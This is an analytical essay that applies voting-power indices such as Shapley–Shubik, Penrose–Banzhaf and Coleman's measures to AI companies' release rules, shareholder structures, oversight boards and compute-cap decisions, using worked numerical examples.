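The main tool in the mathematical theory of voting power is the power index, which measures how often a voter's vote decides the outcome under a given rule. METR's staff have no vote on whether Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model, so their score would be zero, however much their reports influence the people who do vote.

Mathematicians and social scientists developed these indices for legislatures and committees. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), Shapley and Shubik warned that a voting system can contain a bias its designers never suspected. Release rules carry the same risk, because a small change in wording can shift a lot of power between voters.

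### Simple games

A simple game describes a voting rule by listing which groups of voters can pass a proposal. These groups are called winning coalitions, and all others are losing coalitions. *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index* (Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem, 2020) represents the rule as a function v, where v(S) is 1 if the group S wins and 0 if it loses. A proposal that nobody supports must fail, one that everybody supports must pass, and adding a supporter can never turn a winning coalition into a losing one.

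A veto player belongs to every winning coalition, so no proposal can pass without that voter's consent. A dictator can pass or block any proposal alone, which makes everyone else a dummy, a voter whose vote can never change the outcome. A veto player who isn't a dictator can block any proposal but can't guarantee that one passes. *Beyond Ability* (2026) gives the example of members of a board that needs unanimous consent.

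These terms fit the two possible readings of Anthropic's rule for Risk Reports. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must both consent, each is a veto player. If the chief executive's view prevails, the chief executive is a dictator and the RSO is a dummy.

Some rules give voters different numbers of votes and set a quota for passing a proposal. In an example from Kurz and colleagues, four voters have 3, 2, 1 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 4. The voter with 3 votes can pass a proposal with the support of any one other voter. The other three can pass one without that voter only if they all vote for it. The voter with 2 votes is therefore in the same position as the voters with 1.

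### What each measure counts

The Shapley–Shubik index is based on voters joining a proposal's supporters one at a time, in a random order. The pivotal voter is the one who turns the coalition into a winning one. A voter's index is the proportion of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal. In the four-voter example, the largest voter is pivotal when it joins second or third, which happens in half of the orders. The other three share the rest equally, so each has an index of 1/6.

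These indices always add up to 1, so each one is a voter's share of the total power. Shapley and Shubik justify the method on the grounds that only it meets two requirements. Voters in equal positions must get equal power, and combining two independent committees must not change the power that members have within each committee.

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the probability that a voter's vote decides the outcome when each of the others votes by tossing a fair coin. It ignores the order of voting. A voter is critical in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that voter. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, described the measure in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946). The American lawyer John Banzhaf reached it independently in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965).

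Banzhaf applied this to the governing board of Nassau County, New York, where the six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes and a proposal needed 16 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass a proposal. The other three members held five of the 30 votes but were dummies, meaning their votes could never change the outcome.

In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), the sociologist James Coleman also counted each possible group of voters once, without regard to order. He defined separate measures for an individual's power to prevent action, an individual's power to initiate it, and the power of the whole body to act.

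In the table, n is the number of voters, W is the number of winning coalitions, c is the number of those in which the voter is critical, and s is the size of a coalition.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index | The sum of (s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n! over the coalitions in which the voter is critical | If voters join in a random order, how often does this voter secure the result? |
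| Penrose–Banzhaf measure | c / 2^(n − 1) | If everyone else tosses a coin, how often does this vote decide the outcome? |
| Power to prevent | c / W | When a proposal has enough support, how often could this voter sink it by switching? |
| Power to initiate | c / (2^n − W) | When a proposal lacks support, how often could this voter rescue it by switching? |
| Power of the body to act | W / 2^n | How many of the possible combinations of votes pass a proposal? |

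The last measure concerns the voting rule as a whole. Coleman found that the United Nations Security Council's original structure left it nearly unable to act, and that its later enlargement made this slightly worse. The original council had 11 members, and a substantive resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. Of the 2,048 possible coalitions, 57 could pass one, or 2.8%. With 15 members and nine votes required, 848 of 32,768 can, or 2.6%.

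### A release rule worked in full

Suppose a release needs the chief executive's approval and fails if three of four committee members object. This rule is hypothetical because no company publishes its own rule in enough detail to calculate voting power.

The chief executive and the four members each have a vote, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible combinations of votes. A member who doesn't object counts as a yes. A winning coalition must contain the chief executive and at least two members. There are six ways to choose two members, four ways to choose three and one way to choose all four, which makes 11 winning coalitions.

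The Shapley–Shubik index is a voter's probability of being pivotal when the five voters are placed in random order. The chief executive is pivotal when at least two members come earlier, which happens in third, fourth or fifth place. The chief executive's index is therefore 3/5, or 0.6, and the four members share the remaining 0.4 equally, at 0.1 each. The formula gives the same result for a member, who is critical only in a coalition with the chief executive and exactly one colleague. There are three such coalitions, each contributing 2! × 2! / 5! = 1/30, for a total of 0.1.

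The chief executive is critical in all 11 winning coalitions, and a member is critical in three. The other measures follow by division:

| Measure | Chief executive | Each committee member |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Penrose–Banzhaf measure | 11/16 | 3/16 |
| Power to prevent | 1 | 3/11 |
| Power to initiate | 11/21 | 3/21 |

The body's power to act is 11/32, or about 34%. If the chief executive decided alone, it would be 50%.

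A member can block a release by changing their vote in about a quarter of the combinations of votes that would otherwise approve it, and can secure a release in one in seven of those that would not. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of these two powers, so it doesn't show the power to block separately. That is a drawback for a safety committee, whose job is mainly to stop things.

The drawback is easier to see under a stricter rule. Suppose that three of the four members must actively approve a release, so that silence counts as a no, or that all four must approve.

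| Committee rule | Winning coalitions | Member's Shapley–Shubik index | Member's Penrose–Banzhaf measure | Member's power to prevent | Member's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three objections block a release | 11 | 0.1 | 3/16 | 3/11 | 3/21 |
| Three approvals needed | 5 | 0.15 | 3/16 | 3/5 | 3/27 |
| All four approvals needed | 1 | 0.2 | 1/16 | 1 | 1/31 |

The strictest rule gives each member a veto but reduces the Penrose–Banzhaf measure to a third of its original value. When five people can each block a release, someone else has usually blocked it already, so a single vote rarely changes the outcome. A director who cares about stopping a dangerous model would still much prefer this rule, and the measure called the power to prevent reflects that preference.

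The committee's combined share of the Shapley–Shubik index rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and then to 0.8. This fits Shapley and Shubik's general rule that, when several bodies must all approve a measure, a body gains a larger share of the total power if measures become easier to block there. A company could therefore strengthen its safety committee considerably by changing what happens when members stay silent, without giving the committee any new subject to decide.

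### Advisers and boards that can reverse a decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to deploy a model, and the chief executive or a designee decides. If we treat the group as one voter and leave the board aside, the winning coalitions are the chief executive alone and the chief executive with the group. Adding the group never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, so the group is a dummy voter. It scores zero on the Shapley–Shubik index, the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, the power to prevent and the power to initiate.

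The SAG's score would still be zero if the chief executive had followed every recommendation the group ever made. The score is therefore a poor measure of the group's influence, but it correctly reflects the group's rights, because a new chief executive could ignore the SAG from the first day without breaking the rule.

A right to reverse decisions also produces a strange result. Suppose the chief executive approves or refuses each release, and a board may reverse either choice. The board then determines every final outcome, which makes it a dictator and the chief executive a dummy in voting-power terms. The board formally holds all the power even if it has never reversed a decision and its members barely discuss releases.

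OpenAI's framework comes close to this because it lets the board reverse a decision or order a different course. But if OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can only halt a release, it and the chief executive are both veto players, each with an index of 1/2. The chief executive therefore loses half of their formal power when another body can only halt releases, and all of it when that body can reverse any decision.

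By the same logic, a foundation or trust that can replace the directors holds the power instead of the board. An analyst has to stop somewhere, and for a launch tomorrow morning it makes sense to count only the people who can act by then.

A crude correction is to estimate how often the board would learn of a decision in time. If it heard about one release in ten before launch and couldn't undo the others, the board would control 10% of releases and the chief executive 90%. But those figures would describe the company's practice rather than its rule, and outsiders lack good data to estimate them.

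### Anthropic's founders and shareholders

On matters that Anthropic's stockholders decide by simple majority, the founders' company, Founder LLC, is a dictator because its Class F share has 50.1% of the votes. Every other stockholder is a dummy, with no voting power, whether one investor holds the remaining 49.9% or a million do. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

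Within Founder LLC, each of the seven founders has one vote, and four votes normally decide. By symmetry, each founder has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/7. A founder's vote decides the outcome if the other six split three to three, which happens in 20 of their 64 possible combinations of votes, so each founder's Penrose–Banzhaf measure is 20/64, or about 0.31. Because Founder LLC alone can decide the stockholders' vote, the founders have the same scores there, leaving aside the shares they own personally.

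Public investors could regain some power if the founders deadlocked, since the Class F votes would then generally follow the Class A votes. With six founders left, a proposal passes if four of them support it, or if three do and a Class A majority agrees. The Class A holders, as a group, therefore take the missing founder's place on a seven-member committee. Their combined score rises from zero to 1/7 on the Shapley–Shubik index and 20/64 on the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

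The founders' personal shares would count in that Class A vote, but they might not matter much. According to Financial Express, each founder holds about 241 million to 245 million Class A shares, including some options. If the six voted their own shares as they voted inside Founder LLC, the two sides' votes would almost cancel out.

The same arithmetic applies to the vacancy on Anthropic's board before the offering. With all seven seats filled and each director voting independently, every director would have had a Penrose–Banzhaf measure of 20/64, or about 31%. With one seat empty, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a three-to-three tie, which in effect gave him two of seven votes. His vote would then have decided the outcome in 20 of the 32 possible combinations of the other five directors' votes, or 62.5%. The vacancy doubled his measure and lowered each other director's from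 31% to 25%.

### Supermajorities

Under a supermajority rule, the founders can no longer pass a proposal alone, but they can still block one. Suppose a proposal needs three quarters of all votes, and a very large number of small investors hold the Class A shares. Founder LLC has 50.1% of the votes and needs another 24.9 percentage points from the Class A holders, which is about half of their 49.9%. If shareholders join in a random order, Founder LLC is pivotal only when at least that many Class A votes have joined before it, so its index falls from 1 to about 0.5.

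| Share of all votes needed | Share of Class A votes the founders need | Founder LLC's Shapley–Shubik index | Class A holders' combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | None | 1 | 0 |
| Two thirds | 33% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Three quarters | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 85% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

These thresholds are illustrations. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's filed rules include a higher threshold for some decisions inside Founder LLC, but doesn't give the figure. If it were five of seven, each founder's power to prevent would rise from 31% (20/64) to 52% (15/29), and their power to initiate would fall from 31% to about 15% (15/99). Each founder's Shapley–Shubik index would still be 1/7, because the founders would still be in equal positions. The index alone would therefore not show that decisions had become much harder to pass.

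Supermajorities also determine how secure the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is. The original rules let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority was to increase over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, on the blog ailabwatch, describes the exact thresholds as the only news of moderate importance in an earlier version of the company's charter.

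Zvi Mowshowitz reads the October 2026 prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees join them. In a simplified version of that rule, the voters are the founders, the trustees and the employees, and a change to the trust passes if the founders and at least one other voter support it.

| Voter | Shapley–Shubik index | Penrose–Banzhaf measure | Power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
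| Founders | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Trustees | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Employees | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

If the trustees' consent were always necessary, their power to prevent would be 1. The override reduces it to one third and gives the employees the same power over the trust as the trustees. This calculation depends on Mowshowitz's reading being correct, and it counts thousands of employees as a single voter.

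The trust's scores on different decisions can't sensibly be added or averaged. The trust has no vote on general stockholder matters, so it scores zero there, but it is close to a dictator in the election of the Class T directors. Anyone who wants a single figure for the trust's power over Anthropic would have to decide how much each kind of decision matters, which the theory doesn't specify.

### Votes that are not coin tosses

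The Penrose–Banzhaf measure treats each vote as an independent coin toss, which poorly describes a safety committee. The members read the same test results, hear the same briefing and probably agree most of the time. If the chief executive and all four members in the worked release rule each approve 90% of models, a member's vote decides the outcome only when the chief executive and exactly one of the other three members approve. The probability of this is 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 2.4%, compared with nearly 19% under coin tosses.

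The Shapley–Shubik index is somewhat less sensitive to assumptions about how people vote. Kurz and colleagues note that if all voters have the same fixed probability of voting yes, the index is the same whatever that probability is. It also stays the same when votes depend on one another, as long as every combination with the same number of yeses is equally likely. In 1977, the mathematician Philip Straffin showed that the index equals a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote when all voters share the same unknown probability of voting yes, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is a reasonable rough model of directors who react to the same evidence.

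The assumption that votes are independent fails if some voters habitually agree with each other. If Dario and Daniela Amodei always voted alike inside Founder LLC, they would act as one voter with two of the seven votes. Their joint vote would decide the outcome 62.5% of the time, as Dario Amodei's did on the board with the vacant seat. Each of the other five founders would decide it 25% of the time, down from 31%. There is no public evidence that the siblings vote this way, but their family tie is an obvious reason to doubt that their votes are independent.

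### Preferences, information and the agenda

The indices also don't measure what voters want, what they know or who decides what they vote on. A committee that wants to release every model has the same index as one that distrusts them all. A committee's index also stays the same if the committee knows too little to use its power, as may have happened to the SSC before the Hugging Face attack.

Control of the agenda matters because executives choose when to propose a release and in what form. A chief executive who expects the committee to object can add a safeguard first or propose a limited release. The committee then approves everything it sees and looks passive, although the prospect of its objection changed the proposal before the meeting.

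In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004), the economists Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén proposed a measure that takes this behaviour into account. They start with a model of who proposes, who responds and what each player wants, and work out what rational players would do. A player's power is how far the outcome would move if that player's wishes changed slightly. Averaging over the wishes the players might have gives a figure for the rule as a whole.

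For example, suppose the chief executive proposes a number of weeks of extra testing before a launch, and a committee can only accept or refuse. The committee has a minimum it will accept, and the chief executive would rather meet it than cancel the launch. If the chief executive wants two weeks and the committee's minimum is five, the proposal will be five. Raising the minimum by a week adds a week of testing, while a small change in the chief executive's wishes has no effect. The committee's power is therefore 1 and the chief executive's is 0. If the chief executive wanted six weeks, a small change in the committee's minimum would have no effect, so the chief executive's power would be 1 and the committee's 0.

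If both numbers were equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to ten weeks, each side's average power would be 1/2. But if the chief executive's preferred number ranged only from zero to four weeks and the committee's minimum from zero to eight, the committee's number would be higher three quarters of the time, so its power would be 3/4 under the same rule.

This is closer to how a release decision works, and it gives a committee credit for objections that executives anticipate. But it requires assumptions about what everyone wants. An outsider would conclude that the committee was powerful or weak depending on whether they guessed that executives were impatient or cautious.

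### Rules and behaviour

The usual reply to these objections is that the indices measure rules and were never meant to predict behaviour. Coleman wrote that his analysis provides no basis for predicting what people will do, although it is a useful input to such predictions. The political scientist Dan Felsenthal and the mathematician Moshé Machover developed this reply at length. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) summarises their argument that power is an ability to affect outcomes, whether or not someone uses it. They also thought that the factors behind actual power were too complex to analyse in practice, especially when judging whether a rule is good.

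Felsenthal and Machover distinguish power as influence over an outcome from power as an expected share of a fixed prize. They class the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of the second kind. Directors who vote on a release are not dividing a prize, which is a good reason to prefer the Penrose–Banzhaf measure or Coleman's measures for these decisions.

*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* instead treats a person's power as dependent on what the other players want. It describes power by the menu of outcomes a person can choose from, given how everyone else acts. In a yes-or-no vote, the menu has two items if the person's vote is decisive and one if it isn't. The older indices are then averages over the other voters' possible preferences. In the worked release rule, with coin-toss votes, a committee member's average menu has 1 + 3/16 items, and the chief executive's has 1 + 11/16. The two approaches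 are therefore more compatible than the dispute suggests, since an analyst who knows nothing about preferences can use the older indices and refine them later.

The reply works well for somebody designing a rule. A company doesn't know who will be its chief executive or sit on its committee in five years, so a rule that is safe only because the present members are cautious is weak. The reply works much less well for somebody trying to predict whether a particular launch will go ahead, because the members' views and the information they receive are probably more useful for that than any index.

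OpenAI's board in 2023 is a good test of both uses. Each of the six directors had a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/6 and a Penrose–Banzhaf measure of 10/32, while Microsoft and the company's employees scored zero. The indices correctly showed who could dismiss Sam Altman and who could bring him back, but they did not indicate that employees without a vote would get the directors to reverse their decision.

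## Measuring voting power when safety levels and compute caps are graded

A release decision often has more than two possible results, unlike a vote to dismiss a chief executive. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each limited access to a powerful model instead of withholding it or releasing it to everyone.

Suppose a company uses three levels: 0 for a hold, 1 for a restricted release and 2 for a full release. The chief executive and a safety committee each choose a level. The committee can restrict a release but cannot hold a model back, so the outcome is the lower of the executive's level and one more than the committee's level, or min(executive, committee + 1).

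An analyst has to group this rule's three levels into two before applying the yes-or-no indices. If "yes" means any release, the executive decides alone and the committee is a dummy, with a Shapley–Shubik index of 0. If "yes" means a full release, the executive must ask for one and the committee must not ask for a hold, so each has a veto and an index of 1/2. Neither value correctly describes the committee's power under the three-level rule.

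### Abstention as a third vote

The theory of voting power expanded beyond yes-or-no votes largely to account for abstention. In *Ternary Voting Games*, Machover and Felsenthal (1997) let each voter choose yes, no or abstain, and extended the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices to these votes. In *Models and reality*, Felsenthal and Machover (2002) complained that nearly all earlier work had left out abstention. Researchers had even misdescribed the rules of the US legislature and the UN Security Council as not allowing it.

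In the Security Council, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, but the usual count of 848 winning coalitions treats an abstention as a no vote. With three options, the 15 members can vote in 3^15 = 14,348,907 ways. If a permanent member's abstention blocked a resolution, resolutions would pass in 26,025 of these cases. Under the Council's actual practice, they pass in 146,796, more than five times as many.

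*Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* (2013) gives a three-voter example that would also fit a small release committee. One voter, here the chief executive, must vote yes for a proposal to pass, and the other two, here committee members, can block it only if both vote no. If everyone must vote yes or no, the chief executive has a Shapley–Shubik index of 2/3 and each member has 1/6. If they can also abstain, the chief executive's index rises to 22/27 (about 0.81) and each member's falls to 5/54 (about 0.09). A member's abstention counts as consent but the chief executive's counts as refusal, so the chief executive decides the result more often.

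These figures assume that voters choose each of the three options with probability 1/3. Machover admits in *Response to Braham and Steffen* that this assumption "lacks solid conceptual justification". Yes and no are symmetric, which is a reason to give them equal probabilities, but there is no similar reason for choosing a particular probability of abstaining.

Machover also separates voters who stay away from those who attend and declare an abstention. Matthew Braham and Frank Steffen had modelled the first kind as voters who decide whether to take part before deciding how to vote. In a legislature, an absent member normally doesn't count towards the quorum, while one who attends and abstains does. A safety committee's rules would need to cover both cases, since a director who skips a meeting might otherwise delay a release, or let it through, without expressing a view. Machover quotes the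 philosopher Jeremy Bentham in favour of a recorded neutral vote, partly because many such votes would show an assembly that it had not yet deliberated enough. Several neutral votes on a new model would likewise be a useful warning that the committee needed more deliberation.

### Games with several levels

Machover pointed out that the same approach could cover many degrees between total support and total opposition. In 2003 the mathematicians Josep Freixas and William Zwicker published a general theory of such votes. They called the rules (j,k) simple games, where j is the number of levels a voter can choose from and k is the number of possible outcomes.

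Kurz and colleagues number the voters' levels from 0 to j − 1 and the outcomes from 0 to k − 1. A rule v assigns one outcome to every possible combination of votes, and it must meet three conditions:

- If every voter chooses the lowest level, the outcome is the lowest one: v(0, …, 0) = 0.
- If every voter chooses the highest level, the outcome is the highest one: v(j − 1, …, j − 1) = k − 1.
- Raising a vote never lowers the outcome: v(x) ≤ v(y) whenever every voter's level in y is at least as high as in x.

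A yes-or-no vote is a (2,2) simple game, and allowing abstention makes it a (3,2) simple game. The release rule with holds, restricted releases and full releases is a (3,3) simple game with two voters and nine possible combinations of votes.

The levels must have an agreed order. Hold, restricted and full are easy to order, but a company can restrict a model by admitting fewer customers or by switching off some of its abilities. If the executive thinks the first restriction is stricter and the committee thinks the second is, the company can't put the two on one scale. Votes with unordered options need a different theory, which other researchers have studied.

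Kurz and his co-authors take their examples from subjects such as tax rates, pension contributions and the review of conference papers, not from AI companies. The release rules and compute caps analysed here are illustrations, since no company has published a graded voting rule of this kind.

### Credit for narrowing the outcome

Freixas extended the Shapley–Shubik index to these games in *The Shapley–Shubik power index for games with several levels of approval* (2005). In the version that Kurz and colleagues use, voters announce their levels one at a time in a random order, and each level is equally likely. All k outcomes are possible at the start, each announcement may rule some out, and one remains at the end. A voter's index is the average number of outcomes that the voter rules out, divided by k − 1, the total that all voters rule out.

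For the committee that can restrict but never hold, six cases cover everything the first speaker can announce:

| First speaker | Level announced | Outcomes still possible | Ruled out by the executive | Ruled out by the committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Executive | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Executive | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Committee | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Committee | 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 2 | 0 |
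| Committee | 2 | 0, 1 or 2 | 2 | 0 |

The executive rules out 10 of the 12 outcomes and the committee rules out 2, so their indices are 5/6 and 1/6.

Now suppose the committee can also order a hold, and the outcome is the lower of the two levels chosen. The first speaker rules out two outcomes by choosing 0, one by choosing 1 and none by choosing 2, for an average of one. The second speaker rules out the other one on average, so the executive and the committee each score 1/2, which is three times the committee's index without the power to order a hold.

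Kurz and colleagues also give a formula that avoids listing the cases. For any group of voters T, let C(T) be the difference between the outcome when everyone in T chooses the highest level and the outcome when everyone in T chooses the lowest, averaged over all the votes that others might cast and divided by k − 1. Voter i's index is then the sum, over all groups S that include i, of

(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n! × [C(S) − C(S without i)],

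where s is the size of the group and n is the number of voters. With two voters, this reduces to half of C(voter) plus half of 1 − C(other voter).

When the outcome is the lower of the two levels, moving the executive from 0 to 2 raises the outcome by 0, 1 or 2, depending on the committee's level. The average is 1 out of a possible 2, so C(executive) = 1/2. C(committee) is also 1/2, and each index is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. When the committee can only restrict, the same move by the executive raises the outcome by 1, 2 or 2, so C(executive) = 5/6. Moving the committee from 0 to 2 raises the outcome by one level, but only when the executive asks for a full release, so C(committee) = 1/6. The executive's index is 5/12 + 5/12 = 5/6, and the committee's is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. Both results match the count of cases.

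The formula also shows where the yes-or-no version goes wrong. If an analyst divides only the outcomes into two and keeps three levels for both voters' votes, the committee scores 0 on whether there is any release and 1/3 on whether there is a full one. The graded index is always the average of the scores for all possible dividing lines, here 1/6, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one. The earlier figure of 1/2 was higher than 1/3 because that calculation also reduced the votes to yes and no.

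That average gives equal weight to the step from a hold to a restricted release and the step from a restricted to a full release. For a model that could do great harm even with few users, the first step may matter much more. If it counted four times as much as the second, the committee's score would be 4/5 × 0 + 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/15. A committee that can restrict releases but not hold them is therefore weakest when the main danger is letting anyone outside the company use the model.

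### The axioms behind the index

A company that dislikes the story about voters speaking in random order can still accept the index if it accepts certain requirements, or axioms. Kurz and colleagues prove that only this index meets all four of the following:

- **Efficiency:** the voters' scores add up to 1.
- **Symmetry:** voters have equal scores if swapping their votes never changes the outcome.
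- **Null player:** a voter whose vote never changes the outcome scores 0.
- **Average convexity:** if a mixture of some rules has the same average strengths as a mixture of others, the two mixtures of scores must also be the same.

A group's average strength is C(T) in the formula. For example, if a rule's average strengths are halfway between those of two other rules, each voter's score must be halfway between that voter's scores under those two rules.

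For yes-or-no votes, the first three axioms and a simpler fourth one are enough. Any two voting rules can be combined into one that passes a proposal if either original rule would, and another that passes it only if both would. The simpler axiom requires a voter's scores under the two original rules to have the same sum as the voter's scores under the two combined rules.

With three or more levels, other indices also meet those four requirements. Suppose a company fully releases a model if the executive chooses at least level 1 and the committee chooses level 2, and otherwise holds it. The index gives the executive 1/3 and the committee 2/3. A rival index measures each voter's power by assuming that all the others choose the middle level, so it gives the executive 0 and the committee 1. This rival index passes the older test, even though it gives no power to an executive who can block any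 release by choosing level 0.

Average convexity rules out the rival measure, but it is more open to dispute than the other three axioms because the average strengths already treat all levels as equally likely. Someone who rejects that assumption in the random-order account has good reason to reject it here too.

The index also can't distinguish a strict rule from a lax one. Under one rule, a company fully releases a model only if both voters choose 2. Under another, it does so unless both choose 0. The average strengths are identical, so each voter scores 1/2 under either rule. But the company fully releases the model in one of the nine combinations of votes under the first rule and in eight under the second. As with yes-or-no votes, a safety committee would need separate measures of its power to prevent a release and its power to secure one.

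### Other indices and other probabilities

In a yes-or-no vote, the Public Good index counts the winning coalitions that include a given voter and would lose if any member left. *The Public Good index for games with several levels of approval* (Kurz, 2021) extends the index to combinations of votes in which lowering any one vote would lower the outcome.

The rule that lets the committee restrict but never hold has two such combinations. In one, the executive chooses 1 and the committee 0, for an outcome of 1. In the other, the executive chooses 2 and the committee 1, for an outcome of 2. Each voter who chooses a level above 0 scores points equal to the outcome, so the executive has 1 + 2 = 3 points and the committee has 2, or 60% and 40%. Kurz also describes a variant in which each voter scores only the amount the outcome would fall if they lowered their vote by one level, which gives the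 executive 2/3 and the committee 1/3.

The committee's score is therefore 1/6, 1/3 or 2/5, depending on the index. Kurz justifies the variant by assuming that giving support has a downside for the voter, so nobody gives more than the outcome requires. That assumption suits coalition bargaining better than a safety review, in which members should choose the highest level they consider safe, whatever the others choose. The Shapley–Shubik version seems the better choice here.

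Researchers have also extended the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. Freixas and Pons (2021) prove in *An Appropriate Way to Extend the Banzhaf Index for Multiple Levels* that when voters have more than three levels to choose from, the usual extension can fail to preserve the ranking of voters by how useful their support is. This problem would not affect a three-level scale of hold, restricted and full, but it could affect a company that used five or six safety levels.

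How likely voters are to choose each option matters more in graded decisions than in yes-or-no ones. Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem (2019) note in *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* that once voters have a third option, these probabilities can change the Shapley–Shubik index, even if they are the same for every voter.

If p is the probability that the executive asks for a full release, and q the probability that the committee asks for a hold, then working through the six cases gives the committee that can only restrict a score of (p + q)/4. If every level is equally likely, the score is (1/3 + 1/3)/4 = 1/6. But an executive who has spent a year preparing a launch will usually want a full release. If the executive always asks for one, and the committee asks for a hold one time in ten, the score is 1.1/4, or about 0.28. The score rises even though the committee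 asks for a hold less often, because the executive now always makes a request that the committee can restrict.

### Three ways to set a compute cap

Directors voting on a limit for a training run could choose among thousands of numbers, so even a scale with many levels would only approximate their choices. In an interval decision, each voter names any number within a range, and the rule turns those into one number in the same range. The conditions are the same as for graded votes. *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* treats interval decisions as what (j,k) simple games approach when j and k both go to infinity.

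Suppose five directors propose caps of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, in units of 10^26 operations. The board could adopt the lowest proposal, the median (the middle one) or the mean. The table also shows what would happen if the director who proposed 10 switched to 30 or 0.

| Rule | Original cap | The 10 becomes 30 | The 10 becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 4.2 | 8.2 | 2.2 |

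One director can nearly double the mean by proposing a larger number, without persuading anyone. Limiting the size of proposals would reduce this problem, and so would using the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude. The geometric mean gives a cap of about 3.1, which rises to about 3.9 if the proposal of 10 becomes 30. The lowest proposal and the median don't depend on whether directors think in operations or in orders of magnitude.

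*Importance in systems with interval decisions* (Kurz, 2018) extends the Shapley–Shubik index to these rules by measuring how much each voter reduces uncertainty about the result. Before anyone proposes a cap, the result could be anywhere in the range. Each proposal may shrink the range of caps that are still possible, and the voter who made it gets credit for that reduction.

Since all five directors have equal positions, each scores 1/5 under all three rules. The index doesn't help a company choose among them, but the underlying calculation shows how differently they work. If every number in the range is equally likely, the five speakers reduce the uncertainty by these average amounts:

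| Speaker | Lowest | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Second | 17% | 0% | 20% |
| Third | 8% | 50% | 20% |
| Fourth | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Fifth | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Under the lowest rule, the first proposal rules out every higher cap. Under the median rule, the first two directors can't rule out any cap, because the other three could still agree on any number. Under the mean, each proposal shrinks the range of possible caps by a fifth of its original width, whatever number the director names.

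The rules produce different scores when directors have different weights. Kurz and colleagues show that under a weighted mean, each voter's score equals their share of the total weight. To find a weighted median, the board lists the proposals from lowest to highest and adds up the weights of the directors who made them until the sum passes half of the total. Kurz gives the example of four voters with weights of 5, 4, 3 and 1.

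| Weight | Score under the weighted mean | Score under the weighted median |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0 |

Any two of the three largest voters together have more than half the total weight, so the middle of those three voters' proposals always wins. The fourth voter is a dummy, like the smaller members of Nassau County's board. An outside safety expert with a small weight on a company's board would therefore have some influence under a mean but possibly none under a median.

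Discussion before the vote can also change the cap. Kurz describes a model in which people repeatedly move to the average of all opinions close to their own. If "close" means within 1 unit, the directors who began at 1, 2 and 3 all end up at 2, while those at 5 and 10 don't move. The lowest proposal rises from 1 to 2, the median falls from 3 to 2, and the mean stays at 4.2. Real directors wouldn't behave so mechanically, but the example shows that when the lowest proposal sets the cap, a cautious director can lose influence by compromising with colleagues.

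### Honest proposals and Moulin's theorem

The mean also rewards directors for exaggerating. In the original example, the director who proposed 5 gets a cap of 4.2. By proposing 9 instead, that director raises the total to 25 and gets the desired cap of 5. The others could respond by lowering their proposals, and soon none of the proposals would reflect the caps directors actually wanted.

Under the median rule, the same director gains nothing by exaggerating. The cap stays at 3 whether the director proposes 5, 9 or 90. A proposal below 3 could only move the cap further from the 5 the director wants.

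In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin studied voters with single-peaked preferences, meaning that each voter has one favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it on either side. He considered rules that use only the voters' favourite numbers and treat all voters alike. He proved that honesty is always a voter's best policy under such a rule if, and only if, the rule takes the median of the voters' proposals together with some fixed numbers set in advance.

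If the rule must also never choose a number when everyone would prefer another, a board of five needs four fixed numbers, and the cap is the fifth-lowest of the nine proposals and fixed numbers. The fixed numbers determine how cautious the rule is. Two at zero and two at the top of the range give the ordinary median, which is 3 in the example. All four at zero give the lowest proposal. Three at zero and one at the top give the second-lowest, which is 2.

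The lowest rule therefore encourages honesty as much as the median does, and it is more cautious. But a single director can stop all training by proposing zero, so whoever appoints the board has a strong reason to choose only directors who never would. The second-lowest rule looks like a better compromise for a safety committee, because it takes two directors to force a very low cap and four to force a very high one.

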